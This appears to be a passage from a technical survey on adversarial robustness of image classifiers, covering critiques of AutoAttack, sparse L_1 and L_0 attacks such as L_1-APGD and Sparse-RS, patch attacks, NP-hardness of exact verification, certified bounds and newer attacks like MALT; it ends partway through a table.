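Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because it changes images so much that a simple detector can find almost all of them. If a real system rejected these images, the attack would rarely succeed.

Their detector computes the Fourier transform of an image, which measures how much of the image consists of fine or coarse patterns. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, then learns to separate clean images from attacked ones using these measurements. A second version of the detector applies the same transform to the internal features of the network under attack. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results on a network without adversarial training.

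| Attack | Success without a detector | Missed by detector using the image | Missed by detector using network features |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.08% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD | 99.27% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0.00% | 0.33% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.33% | 47.00% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 42.67% | 40.67% |

The detector easily finds images made by AutoAttack, and finds those made by FGSM and PGD just as easily. It does little better than guessing on DeepFool and on Carlini and Wagner's attack, both of which look for the smallest perturbation that works. The table therefore shows a difference between fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks, with little that is specific to AutoAttack.

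This difference in size is very large on an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner needed an average L_2 distance of 0.17 on their ordinary CIFAR-10 network, while an L_∞ perturbation that uses the full 8/255 on every value has an L_2 norm of 1.74. AutoAttack also includes a minimum-norm attack, FAB, but it runs only on images that APGD has failed to break, and there are hardly any of those on an undefended network. The images given to the detector therefore almost certainly came from APGD.

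Lorenz and colleagues also tried smaller values of ε on larger images and report that AutoAttack still did worse than other attacks with the detector in place. As the resolution increased from 32 to 128 pixels, the detector caught FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack more easily, but DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack remained hard to detect. They conclude that results on small CIFAR-10 images may not carry over to practical systems.

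The experiment is weaker evidence about how safe a detector would make a system. The attacks targeted only the classifier, and the detector was trained on examples from the same attacks. An attacker who knew about the detector could include it in the loss and search for an image that fools both. The detector's scores on CIFAR-10 also imply that it rejects about 8% of clean images, if the test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked ones.

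RobustBench measures whether a misclassified image exists inside the ball, and a detector outside the network doesn't affect that. On a strongly robust network, many of the images on which AutoAttack succeeds have no adversarial example much closer than 8/255, so even a minimum-norm attack would need a large perturbation. Lorenz and colleagues didn't test any strongly robust networks, although these are the ones in contention for the top places on the leaderboard.

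## Attacks that change few inputs, in the L_1 and L_0 norms

An attacker with an L_1 or L_0 bound usually does better to change a few values a lot, whereas a typical L_∞ or L_2 attack changes nearly every value in the image a little. Large changes soon push a value to its minimum or maximum, so the box constraint matters far more in L_1 than in L_∞ or L_2. In L_0 the attacker must also choose which pixels to change, and gradients are a poor guide to that choice.

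### The steepest L_1 step inside the box

Without the box constraint, the steepest L_1 step changes only the value with the largest gradient entry, and changes it by the full radius. The usual L_1 radius on CIFAR-10 is 12, but no value can change by more than 1, so clipping would remove at least eleven twelfths of the step. By contrast, at an L_∞ radius of 8/255, clipping affects only values within eight brightness levels of black or white.

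In the toy classifier with an L_1 radius of 0.17, the steepest step would use the whole budget to raise the third input, but clipping limits the increase to 0.1. The class 2 logit then reaches 1.8, below the required 2, and 0.07 of the budget is left unused.

*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) includes the box in the problem that defines the step. The solution moves the inputs in the same order as FAB's L_1 projection, largest gradient entry first, but stops when the budget runs out. On the toy classifier, the step uses the remaining 0.07 of the budget on the first input, which raises the class 2 logit to 2.01 and changes the label.

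The box constraint therefore makes the best step less sparse. If the gradient is equally likely to point up or down, a value can move by half its range on average before it reaches a limit, so a budget of ε is enough to move about 2ε values to their limits. For uniformly random pixel values at ε = 12, Croce and Hein calculated that the expected number of changed values is 24.67, and they proved that it is at least (⌊3ε⌋ + 1)/2, which is 18.5. The best single step on a CIFAR-10 image thus changes about 25 of its 3,072 values.

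### Projecting onto the ball and the box together

Earlier L_1 versions of PGD returned to the permitted set in two stages. They projected onto the L_1 ball and then clipped to the box. The result is always a permitted point, but often not the nearest one. Croce and Hein instead compute the exact projection. Let v_i be the proposed change to value i, and let r_i be the room that value has in the direction of the change. The projected change keeps the sign of v_i and has size

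|δ_i| = max(0, min(|v_i| − λ, r_i))

The projection subtracts λ from the size of every change, sets any that would be negative to zero, and caps the rest at the edge of the box. If clipping alone brings the proposal within the budget, λ is zero. Otherwise, λ is the number that makes the resulting sizes add up to ε. Finding λ mainly requires sorting 2d numbers, so the exact projection takes about as long as projection onto the L_1 ball alone.

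Suppose an attack on the toy classifier has reached δ = (0.085, 0, 0.085), where the class 2 logit is 1.995, and adds 0.17 to the third input. The proposal (0.085, 0, 0.255) has an L_1 norm of 0.34, twice the budget.

| Method | After the L_1 ball | Final perturbation | L_1 norm | Class 2 logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball first, then clip | (0, 0, 0.17) | (0, 0, 0.1) | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Exact projection | – | (0.07, 0, 0.1) | 0.17 | 2.01 |

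The two-stage method subtracts 0.085 from both changes. This removes the change to the first input to leave room in the budget for a change to the third that the box constraint then does not allow. The exact projection subtracts only 0.015 and uses the whole budget.

Croce and Hein prove that the two-stage result is never farther from the clean image in L_1 than the exact projection, and is strictly closer under fairly weak conditions. In a simulation with random images and gradients, the two-stage result lay far inside the ball when a step changed fewer than 50 values, while the exact projection stayed on the surface. Attacks that use the two-stage method therefore rarely reach part of the threat model. Switching to the exact projection improved nearly every L_1 version of PGD that they tried, including other researchers' versions.

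### L_1-APGD

Croce and Hein's L_1-APGD uses the exact projection and, like ordinary APGD, adjusts itself to the number of iterations available. Each step changes the t values with the largest gradient entries, all by the same amount:

δ ← P(δ + η·h/t)

Here P is the exact projection, η is the step size, and h holds the sign of the gradient for the t chosen values and zero elsewhere.

SLIDE, an L_1 attack that Tramèr and Boneh published in 2019, takes steps of the same form but changes a fixed share of the values, 1% by default, which is 31 values on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein tried five settings for this share on 12 networks. 1% worked best on eight, 3% on three and 0.1% on one, so a tester would have to tune the share for each network.

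L_1-APGD instead starts with many changed values and reduces their number during the run. The first steps change a fifth of all values, so with η = 12 on a CIFAR-10 image, they change 614 values by about 0.02 each. Steps that change only 25 values would be closer to the theoretical optimum, but they would explore the image too slowly for an attack that usually has only about 100 iterations.

After every 4% of the iterations, the attack counts how many values of the clean image the best perturbation so far changes, and sets t to that count divided by 1.5. The steps therefore become sparser as the perturbation does. The rule does not use 2ε, but Croce and Hein found that the average number of values changed per step ended up close to 2ε.

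The step size also depends on the sparsity, whereas in ordinary APGD it depends on whether the loss is rising. The step size starts at ε. If t has fallen by less than 5% since the last check, the attack divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. If t has fallen by more, the attack resets the step size to ε and returns to the best point found so far, because sparser steps can reach parts of the ball that the earlier steps could not. In ordinary APGD, the step size never increases. L_1-APGD also omits the momentum term.

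The stronger version of the attack begins outside the permitted L_1 ball of radius ε. The points with the highest loss usually lie on the ball's edges and corners, which are hard to reach from inside it but lie in the interior of any larger ball. The attack therefore spends 30% of its iterations at radius 3ε, 30% at 2ε and the last 40% at ε, projecting its current point onto the smaller ball each time the radius shrinks. In tests on two CIFAR-10 networks, the single-radius version with 25 iterations already beat SLIDE and another L_1 version of PGD with 100, and starting with larger radii improved it further.

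### Comparison with other L_1 attacks

Croce and Hein compared the attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 12. They ran each attack for 100 iterations, except EAD, the elastic-net attack, which ran for 900. B&B, by Brendel and colleagues, starts from an image of another class and moves along the decision boundary towards the clean image. The table gives robust accuracy for five of the 12 networks.

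| Network | EAD | SLIDE | B&B | FAB | L_1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against L_1 attacks | 64.6% | 66.6% | 62.4% | 67.5% | 61.3% |
| Trained against L_∞, L_2 and L_1 attacks | 51.6% | 53.2% | 50.7% | 54.6% | 49.7% |
| Trained against L_2 attacks | 40.3% | 35.1% | 36.8% | 39.9% | 30.2% |
| Trained against L_∞ attacks | 25.1% | 19.7% | 18.7% | 31.1% | 13.1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 44.9% | 33.3% | 72.6% | 78.9% | 41.4% |

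L_1-APGD was the best white-box attack on every network except k-winners-take-all, the defence whose abrupt score changes had also interfered with gradient-based attacks in L_∞. It led by 0.5 to 1.4 points on the four networks whose training included L_1 attacks, and by 3.8 to 5.3 points on the seven others.

Ten restarts narrowed the gap. B&B then came within 2.2 points of the full L_1 ensemble on 11 of the 12 networks and slightly beat it on one. But B&B is much slower than L_1-APGD. It took 3,612 seconds to run 100 iterations on 1,000 ImageNet images, while L_1-APGD took 254 seconds.

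### The L_1 versions of Square Attack and AutoAttack

Square Attack originally had no L_1 version. Croce and Hein adapted its L_2 version, which moves perturbation from one window of the image to another, but clipping the result to the box worked poorly. They therefore multiply the perturbation by three before the exact projection. The projection reduces the size of every change by the same amount, which sets small changes to zero, while the box limits the large ones. This makes the perturbation sparser.

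On the network trained against L_1 attacks, this version reduced robust accuracy to 71.8% after 5,000 queries. Two other black-box attacks, the Pointwise Attack and ZO-ADMM, reduced it to 79.7% and 86.3%. ZO-ADMM usually found adversarial examples but could not shrink them to the required norm within the query limit. On k-winners-take-all, Square Attack reduced robust accuracy to 20.2%, less than half the accuracy remaining after L_1-APGD.

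L_1 AutoAttack combines five runs of L_1-APGD on the cross-entropy loss, five on the targeted DLR loss, targeted FAB on nine classes and one run of the L_1 Square Attack. Croce and Hein compared it on 12 networks with the combined result of five other attacks, which together used more than twice as much computation. Robust accuracy under L_1 AutoAttack was lower on seven networks, the same on one, and at most 0.7 points higher on the other four.

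Five of the networks had published L_1 results at this radius. For the three trained against attacks in several norms, accuracy under L_1 AutoAttack was 3 to 7 points lower than published, for example 46.5% instead of 53.0%. The published results for the other two, which were not trained against L_1 attacks, overestimated robustness far more. L_1 AutoAttack reduced accuracy from the reported 59.63% to 7.6% for one, and from 81.18% to 15.1% for the other. The 15.1% is for a version that Croce and Hein retrained because the network's developers could not share the original.

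### Why L_1 training failed with weaker attacks

A weak attack is more harmful in adversarial training, where the network learns from the attack's output. Earlier researchers had found that training against L_1 attacks alone barely worked, with one group reporting less than 8% robust accuracy at ε = 12.

Croce and Hein reproduced the failure by training a network on ten-step SLIDE. For about 4,000 training iterations the network was robust to both SLIDE and L_1-APGD. Then its accuracy under L_1-APGD fell close to zero, while its accuracy under SLIDE stayed high. Networks trained on FGSM had failed in a similar way in L_∞, but FGSM takes only one step. Croce and Hein suspect that SLIDE's perturbations all have about the same sparsity, so the network becomes robust only to perturbations of that sparsity.

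Training with ten steps of L_1-APGD avoided the collapse. The network kept 60.3% accuracy under L_1 AutoAttack, compared with 51.9% for the best earlier network. Five attacks outside the ensemble lowered its accuracy to 59.7%, a very small drop that may mean the network adapted slightly to L_1-APGD. Making SLIDE's steps less sparse also prevented the collapse, but robust accuracy reached only about 50%. Croce and Hein did not test their explanation directly, and the SLIDE result fits it only partly, because SLIDE's sparsity was still fixed.

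### How concentrated an L_1 attack has to be

An L_1 budget permits sparse perturbations but does not require them. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested how much less often an attack succeeds when no single value may change by more than a cap c. They kept the L_1 budget and added the cap to the projection by replacing the room r_i with the smaller of r_i and c. They then ran L_1-APGD, SLIDE and the minimum-norm attack FMN on six combinations of dataset and ordinary network. The L_1 budget was 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet.

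For each of the 18 settings, they chose the tightest cap they had tested that preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success. The chosen caps were all 32/255 or lower, and some were only 2/255. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, and the peak change fell by a median of 80%. The 97% follows largely from the selection rule, so the size of the caps is more informative. With a budget of 4 and a cap of 2/255, an attack that spends its whole budget must change at least 510 values.

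Shirian and colleagues also measured the effective number of changed values, ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂², which counts equal changes fully and tiny ones hardly at all. For the toy perturbation (0.07, 0, 0.1), it is 1.94. At the chosen caps, it nearly tripled in the median setting. The capped attacks' smaller L_1 norms do not fully explain this increase. The team reran L_1-APGD without a cap on each ImageNet image, at the L_1 norm the capped attack had used on that image. The median peak change was 0.457 without the cap and 0.016 with it.

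The attack has to apply the cap during its search. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, L_1-APGD with a cap of 16/255 succeeded on 92% of images. When the researchers ran it without a cap and clipped the perturbation to 16/255 afterwards, it succeeded on 47%. For FMN, success fell from 92% to 4%. Clipping afterwards removes part of the change, and the attack can't move that part to other inputs, as with the third input of the toy classifier.

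A single run of L_1-APGD can substantially overestimate L_1 robustness on ImageNet. On a vision transformer, the attack succeeded on 63.50% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped attack must have missed adversarial examples on at least 15% of the images. On a ResNet-50, a cap of 64/255 raised success by 4 points with one run and by 2 points with the best of five, so restarts narrow the gap but don't close it.

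Adversarially trained networks gave more varied results. On Croce and Hein's L_1-trained network, L_1-APGD kept 97% of its success with a cap of 32/255, and on a network trained in three norms it needed 64/255. On two transformers trained against L_∞ attacks, none of the caps preserved 95% of its success. This makes sense, because L_∞ training makes a network resist small changes everywhere, so an L_1 attacker has to rely on large ones. The best cap also depends on the attack. SLIDE needed only 4/255 on one of these transformers, but it succeeded on only 6% of images there, compared with 21% for L_1-APGD.

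### Norms between L_1 and L_2

Choosing a p between 1 and 2 also changes how widely an attack spreads its perturbation. For the study described in the first section, Duhme and colleagues measured sparsity in two ways. One was the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. The other was the Hoyer measure:

(√d − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂) / (√d − 1)

This measure is 0 when all changes have the same size and 1 when only one value changes. It depends on the same ratio of norms as the effective number of changed values in the study by Shirian and colleagues. They measured smoothness by checking how much each perturbation changed when they blurred it or removed its fine detail, and by comparing each pixel with a linear prediction from its neighbours.

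On average, both sparsity measures peaked near p = 1.3, not at p = 1 as one might expect, and smoothness stopped increasing at about p = 1.4. The best compromise between sparsity and smoothness was around p = 1.3 for convolutional networks and usually between 1.4 and 1.5 for transformers. It varied more after adversarial training.

The result near p = 1 depends partly on the algorithm. Duhme and colleagues used L_1-APGD at p = 1 and Auto-Frank-Wolfe for every larger p. Auto-Frank-Wolfe repeatedly finds the point of the permitted set that maximises a linear approximation of the loss and uses it to choose the next step, so it needs no projection. It does not work at exactly p = 1, so they also ran it at p = 1.01, where the threat model is almost the same. The two attacks' perturbations still differed noticeably in sparsity. L_1-APGD changed more values on most networks, but the paper's text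 contradicts itself on which attack was sparser by the other measures. The peak at p = 1.3 therefore does not show that L_1 bounds are bad at producing sparse perturbations, since a different L_1 attack might have moved it.

On networks trained against attacks with random p between 1 and 2, attacks with p near 1 had to change almost the whole image to reach the target accuracy. On the two L_∞-trained transformers, L_1-APGD instead needed concentrated changes. The difference is probably due to the training, because the networks trained with random p had already learned to resist sparse perturbations.

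### Why the L_0 problem is combinatorial

An L_0 bound limits only the number of changed pixels, k. The attacker has to choose which pixels to change and what colours to give them. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so there are more than 10^48 ways to choose 24 of them.

The set of images permitted under an L_0 limit is also not convex. With k = 1, an attack may change either the first pixel or the second, but the point halfway between the two resulting images changes both and is forbidden. The attack therefore cannot gradually shift its change from one pixel to the other. The L_1 ball is convex, so an optimiser can shift the budget from one value to another in small steps.

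Gradients are also less useful because they describe small changes, while an L_0 attacker can take a pixel from black to white. On the toy classifier with k = 1, the gradient of the runner-up's logit is largest for the third input. Raising that input as far as the box allows gives a class 2 logit of 1.8, which is too low to change the label. But setting the first or the second input to 1 raises the class 3 logit to 3.5, and setting the third to 0 raises it to 5.5. These are the only three of the six ways of setting one input to 0 or 1 that change the label.

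### CornerSearch and PGD for L_0

CornerSearch, one of two L_0 attacks that Croce and Hein proposed in 2019, needs no gradients. It first changes each pixel separately to each of the eight colours at the corners of the colour cube, where every channel is either 0 or 1, and ranks these changes by their effect on the classifier's scores. It then tests combinations of highly ranked changes. The ranking ignores how changes interact, and it alone takes eight queries per pixel, or 401,408 for an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels.

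Their second attack, PGD_0, takes a gradient step on the whole image and then projects it back by keeping only k changed pixels. It is much faster than the first, but a pixel that has little effect in the first few steps may be dropped before the attack can find a good colour for it. Croce and Hein also developed versions of their sparse attacks that limit how much each pixel may change, to make the perturbations harder to see.

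### Sparse-RS, random search over pixels and colours

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) applies the random search behind Square Attack to sparse perturbations. Random search only needs to generate permitted images and compare their scores, so it works even when the set of permitted images is not convex.

1. Choose k pixels at random and give each one a random corner colour.
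2. Restore some of the changed pixels to their original colours, and give the same number of other pixels random corner colours.
3. Query the classifier, and keep the new image if the margin has moved towards misclassification.
4. Stop if the label is wrong. Otherwise return to step 2.

The attack always changes all k pixels it is allowed to change. In ordinary runs on ImageNet, it replaces 15% of them at each step in the first 50 queries. The share then falls in eight stages to 1.5% after 8,000 of the 10,000 queries. With k = 50, the attack replaces seven or eight pixels per step at first and one at the end. Square Attack similarly shrinks its squares as the search proceeds.

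The table compares robust accuracy when the attacker may change 50 pixels on ImageNet, about 0.1% of the image, or 24 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet networks have no defence.

| Attack | ImageNet, VGG | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, L_2 training | CIFAR-10, L_1 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD_0 (white-box) | 13.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% | 27.3% |
| CornerSearch | 18.0% | 28.0% | 40.7% | 35.1% |
| Sparse-RS | 1.8% | 4.2% | 14.3% | 19.0% |

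Sparse-RS beat the white-box attack on every network by 8 to 17 points. The cause is more likely the difficulty of the L_0 problem than gradient masking, which such a gap would suggest in L_∞, because the gap also occurs on ordinary networks. CornerSearch did worse than Sparse-RS on ImageNet despite using 600,000 queries per image, 60 times as many, but Croce and colleagues could test it on only 100 images.

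The median successful attack also needs far fewer queries than these limits allow. On VGG, half of the images needed at most 88 queries when the attack could change 50 pixels, and at most 25 when it could change 150. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled both ImageNet networks on every image they had classified correctly.

If colour channels are counted separately, the attacker can change only 50 numbers instead of 50 pixels, which makes the attack harder. In this setting, the best competing white-box attack, PDPGD, came much closer to Sparse-RS, which uses random search. PDPGD reduced accuracy to 10.4% on VGG and 12.8% on ResNet-50, compared with 7.2% and 11.2% for Sparse-RS. In targeted attacks that could change 150 numbers, PDPGD was better on both networks. On ResNet-50, it reached the target class for 94.2% of images, compared with 80.0% for Sparse-RS.

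Croce and colleagues also tested Sparse-RS on two MNIST classifiers that run a computationally heavy optimisation for every prediction, which makes gradients impractical to compute. With 12 changed pixels, the Pointwise Attack had reduced their accuracy to 69% and 77%, while Sparse-RS reduced it to 45% and 49% on 100 images. They also attacked a malware detector that represents each Android app by 545,333 yes-or-no features. They allowed Sparse-RS only to add features, because removing one might break the app, and it again needed fewer queries than attacks that estimate gradients.

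### How many queries the search should need

Croce and colleagues analysed a simplified version that replaces one element at a time and attacks a linear classifier with d yes-or-no inputs. The best attack changes the k inputs with the most harmful weights, but an attacker can often succeed with any k of the m most harmful. Suppose the current set already contains i of these m. The next query improves the count if it removes one of the k − i other elements and adds one of the m − i harmful inputs still outside the set, which has probability

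((k − i)/k) · ((m − i)/(d − k))

The expected number of queries for this improvement is one divided by the probability. Adding up the improvements from i = 0 to k − 1 gives the expected total, which is less than

(d − k)·k·(ln k + 2) / (m − k)

An ImageNet image has 150,528 values, and estimating every weight separately would take about that many queries. Random search needs fewer than about 16,000 if 150 of the 10,000 most harmful values are enough, but it loses this advantage if it must find the exact best 150. Real networks are not linear, and changing one pixel can alter the effect of another, so the calculation shows why random search can need relatively few queries but does not predict how many it will need on a given network.

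### Gradient-based L_0 attacks since Sparse-RS

Two later attacks make the L_0 problem better suited to gradient methods. One is Sparse-PGD, which Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2024. It splits the perturbation into a mask that selects pixels and a second array that holds their changes, and updates both by gradient steps. A pixel outside the mask can keep a useful change in the second array and re-enter the mask later, which the projection in PGD_0 does not allow.

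Cinà and colleagues presented σ-zero at ICLR 2025. It is a minimum-norm attack that replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation:

Σ δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ)

A change much larger than √σ adds almost 1 to the sum, and a much smaller one adds almost 0. Unlike the exact count, the sum has a gradient that an optimiser can follow to remove small changes. Duhme and colleagues cite σ-zero as evidence that relaxing the norm in this way improves the trade-off between accuracy and perturbation size. Both attacks are newer than the comparisons in *Sparse-RS*, so its reported lead over white-box methods does not cover them.

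### Patches and frames

In a patch attack, the changed pixels form one square that the attacker can place anywhere in the image. Sparse-RS searches for the square's position and content together. In untargeted attacks, it makes four changes to the content for each change of position. The position can initially shift by up to three quarters of the image's width, and this limit shrinks to zero during the run. To change the content, Sparse-RS recolours random squares within the patch, and near the end it changes single colour channels of single pixels.

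A frame attack may change only a border along the edges of the image. A border two pixels wide on an image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 1,776 pixels, or 3.5% of the total, and usually covers nothing important. Squares that fit inside this border would be tiny, so the attack draws larger squares that overlap it and recolours only the overlap.

The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks on ImageNet with at most 10,000 queries. The white-box attacks use PGD on the same patch or frame.

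| Threat model | Attack | VGG | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, 20 by 20 pixels | Sparse-RS | 87.8% | 79.5% |
| Patch, 20 by 20 pixels | White-box | 98.3% | 82.2% |
| Frame, 2 pixels wide | Sparse-RS | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Frame, 2 pixels wide | White-box | 100% | 100% |

Gradient-based attacks outperform Sparse-RS on frames and patches, although PGD_0 does not on scattered pixels. A frame has a fixed position and a patch has a limited number of possible ones, so the attack mainly has to choose colours, which PGD does well. The gap is larger for targeted patches of 40 by 40 pixels. With VGG, Sparse-RS reached the chosen class on 72.7% of images and the white-box attack on 99.4%.

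Sparse-RS can also build a universal patch, which is meant to push any image towards one chosen class wherever the patch appears. The attack optimises the patch on 30 training images at random positions and replaces the images and positions every 10,000 iterations, so that the patch does not depend on them. Patches of 50 by 50 pixels worked on about 71% of new images with VGG and 30% with ResNet-50. When Croce and colleagues built patches by white-box PGD on one of these networks and tested them on the other, the patches worked on at most 3.3% of images.

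## How close these attacks come to the true worst case

Every attack described so far gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, but the true value may be much lower. A tester can narrow the gap by proving that some images have no adversarial example, which gives a lower bound, or by running a stronger attack, which reduces the upper bound. On small networks the two bounds can nearly meet. For the large networks at the top of RobustBench, testers mostly have to compare attacks with one another.

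### Why the exact problem is hard

For a network with ReLU units, deciding whether an L_∞ ball contains a misclassified input is NP-complete. A proposed adversarial example can be checked quickly, but every known algorithm that always gives the right answer takes exponential time in the worst case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved the underlying result for linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs by encoding the NP-complete problem 3-SAT as a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can be assigned values that satisfy every clause in a list. Each clause requires at least one of three statements to hold, for example "x_1 is true, x_2 is true or x_3 is false".

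Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not x" becomes 1 − x. If q_1, q_2 and q_3 are the three statements of clause i, then ReLU units can compute

y_i = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q_1 + q_2 + q_3))

Each y_i is 1 if at least one of its three statements is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum of all y_i reaches n only if the assignment satisfies every clause.

Pixel values can also lie between 0 and 1, so the construction must rule out intermediate values. Katz and colleagues use max(0, τ − x) + max(0, x − 1 + τ) for a tiny τ and require the result to lie between 0 and τ. As printed, this fails because both terms are zero at x = 0.5, which the condition allows. The proof is easy to repair with max(0, x − ½) + max(0, ½ − x), which equals |x − ½| and reaches ½ only when x is 0 or 1.

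The repaired parts also give a direct example of a hard attack problem. Take a grey image, with every value at 0.5, and an L_∞ radius of 0.5. Let the correct class have the constant logit n + k/2, and let the only wrong class have the logit

Σ y_i + Σ |x_j − ½|

A 3-SAT formula can be encoded as a network in which the wrong class can tie with the correct one only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is satisfied. An attack that always found an adversarial example when one existed could therefore solve any 3-SAT problem. Networks trained on images may be easier to search than this artificial one, but there is no general guarantee.

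### What exact solvers can do

Once a solver fixes which ReLU units are active (passing on their input) and which are inactive (giving zero), the network is linear, and the standard simplex algorithm can search for an adversarial example. But a network with 300 units has 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of active and inactive units.

Reluplex, a solver by Katz and colleagues, avoids checking most combinations of active and inactive units. It treats each unit's input and output as separate variables, temporarily allows values that are inconsistent with the ReLU function, and corrects them one at a time. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case for a unit only when these corrections are not enough. The researchers tested it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units, and it never had to split on most of the units.

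On one of these networks, Reluplex took 24 seconds to find an adversarial example at an L_∞ radius of 0.05 around a certain input, and 609 seconds to prove that none existed at 0.025. The minimum distance for that input therefore lies between the two radii, and further runs could narrow the range. Around another input, a proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 but 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at 0.1. Larger balls usually let more units change state, which leaves more cases to rule out, and image networks can have millions of units.

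### Certified lower bounds

Certification methods save time by calculating an upper bound on how far any wrong logit can rise relative to the correct one inside the ball, rather than the exact maximum. If the correct class stays ahead even at this bound, the image is safe. Otherwise, the image may be vulnerable or the bound may be too loose.

The simplest bounding method passes a range of possible values through the network, layer by layer. Its bound can be loose even for |x − ½|, the sum of two ReLU outputs used above. If x ranges from 0 to 1, each output lies between 0 and ½, so the method gives an upper bound of 1 for the sum. The true maximum is ½, because the two units are never active together. A solver that treats x below ½ and x above ½ separately finds the exact maximum, but each such split can double the work.

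Lipschitz-based methods build the network so that no logit changes faster than a known rate L. The gap between two logits can shrink by at most 2Lε within a radius ε, so no perturbation within that radius can change the prediction if the top logit leads the runner-up by more than 2Lε. In the toy classifier, the fastest-changing logit has a rate of 15 in L_∞ and the gap to the runner-up is 0.6. This rule certifies a radius of 0.6/30 = 0.02, but the nearest adversarial example is at 0.067. Training the network so that the method can certify more images can make the certificates tighter.

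Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network in this way. At an L_∞ radius of 0.3, a verifier proved that 93.32% of the test images are safe, and attacks lowered the accuracy to 93.96%. That leaves 64 of the 10,000 images undecided, so a perfect attack could lower the accuracy by at most another 0.64 points.

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, researchers mostly obtain such brackets for small networks or small radii. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for a seven-layer convolutional network, at radii of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and only 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also uses 1/255 for a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Its comparison leaves out CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where Lipschitz-based networks clearly outperform certified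 ReLU networks.

The leading networks on RobustBench are much larger, and the leaderboard publishes no certificates for them. Based on the published results, the true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 73.71% for the CIFAR-10 leader at 8/255, and from 0 to 59.68% for the ImageNet leader at 4/255. The true values are probably near the upper ends, because many different attacks give similar results, but that agreement doesn't prove it.

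Certified accuracy also remains low for networks designed to have it. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracies of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at 1.5, both higher than those of the methods it compares with its own. Clean accuracy was 85.4% on CIFAR-10 and 72.3% on ImageNet. The radii are typical of L_2 certificates. These figures are not lower bounds on the robust accuracy of the RobustBench networks, because a certificate applies only to the network it was computed for.

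### Attacks that claim to match or beat AutoAttack

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, proposed MultiTargeted, an earlier rival to AutoAttack. It runs PGD on the targeted margin loss once for each wrong class and keeps the best result. If the logits are linear in the input, this finds the best perturbation exactly, because each run has a single best corner of the allowed region to find.

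MultiTargeted reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group to 44.03%. AutoAttack later reduced it to 44.04%, leaving one more image correctly classified. On the group's MNIST network, MultiTargeted reduced accuracy to 88.36%. Gowal and colleagues report that MultiTargeted often needs fewer steps than other versions of PGD, but targeting every wrong class takes nine runs on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet.

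*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) switches losses during a single run, which takes less computation. Compared with PGD using one loss, combining cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by 1.05 points on average, and combining cross-entropy with DLR lowered it by 1.39. PGD with one loss is a much weaker standard than AutoAttack. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* instead divides a run into two stages, and in each stage the step size falls from 2ε to almost zero along a cosine curve.

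Adaptive Auto Attack, from *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022), saves computation by abandoning images that seem unlikely to break. The saving could be large, because about 94% of AutoAttack's gradient computations on the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group go to the 4,404 images that it never breaks. However, abandoned images count as robust, so abandoning too many would overestimate robustness. Adaptive Auto Attack also chooses a starting direction suited to the network instead of a uniformly random one. Starting in the opposite direction made the attack weaker. Both changes also improved other attacks.

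### MALT and the choice of target class

AutoAttack's nine target classes cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the nearest wrong class may not be among them. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) chooses targets by their estimated distance, using the same linear formula as DeepFool and FAB. MALT applies the formula only once, at the clean image, to the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, then runs targeted APGD on the nine that seem nearest. On the toy classifier, it would try class 3 before the runner-up. On two ImageNet images that AutoAttack failed to break, MALT succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits.

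The estimate is useful only if the gradients stay similar between the clean image and the adversarial example. Melamed and colleagues prove a result of this kind for two-layer networks with smooth activations, for data in a low-dimensional subspace and perturbations perpendicular to it. They also found that the gradients of two large robust networks hardly changed when the image moved in a random direction within the usual L_∞ ball, but changed more when it moved in the direction an attack would take.

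The tests covered four CIFAR-100 networks and five ImageNet networks, all ranked near the top of RobustBench when the paper appeared. MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, and on a few more for eight of the nine networks.

| Dataset | Reduction in robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|
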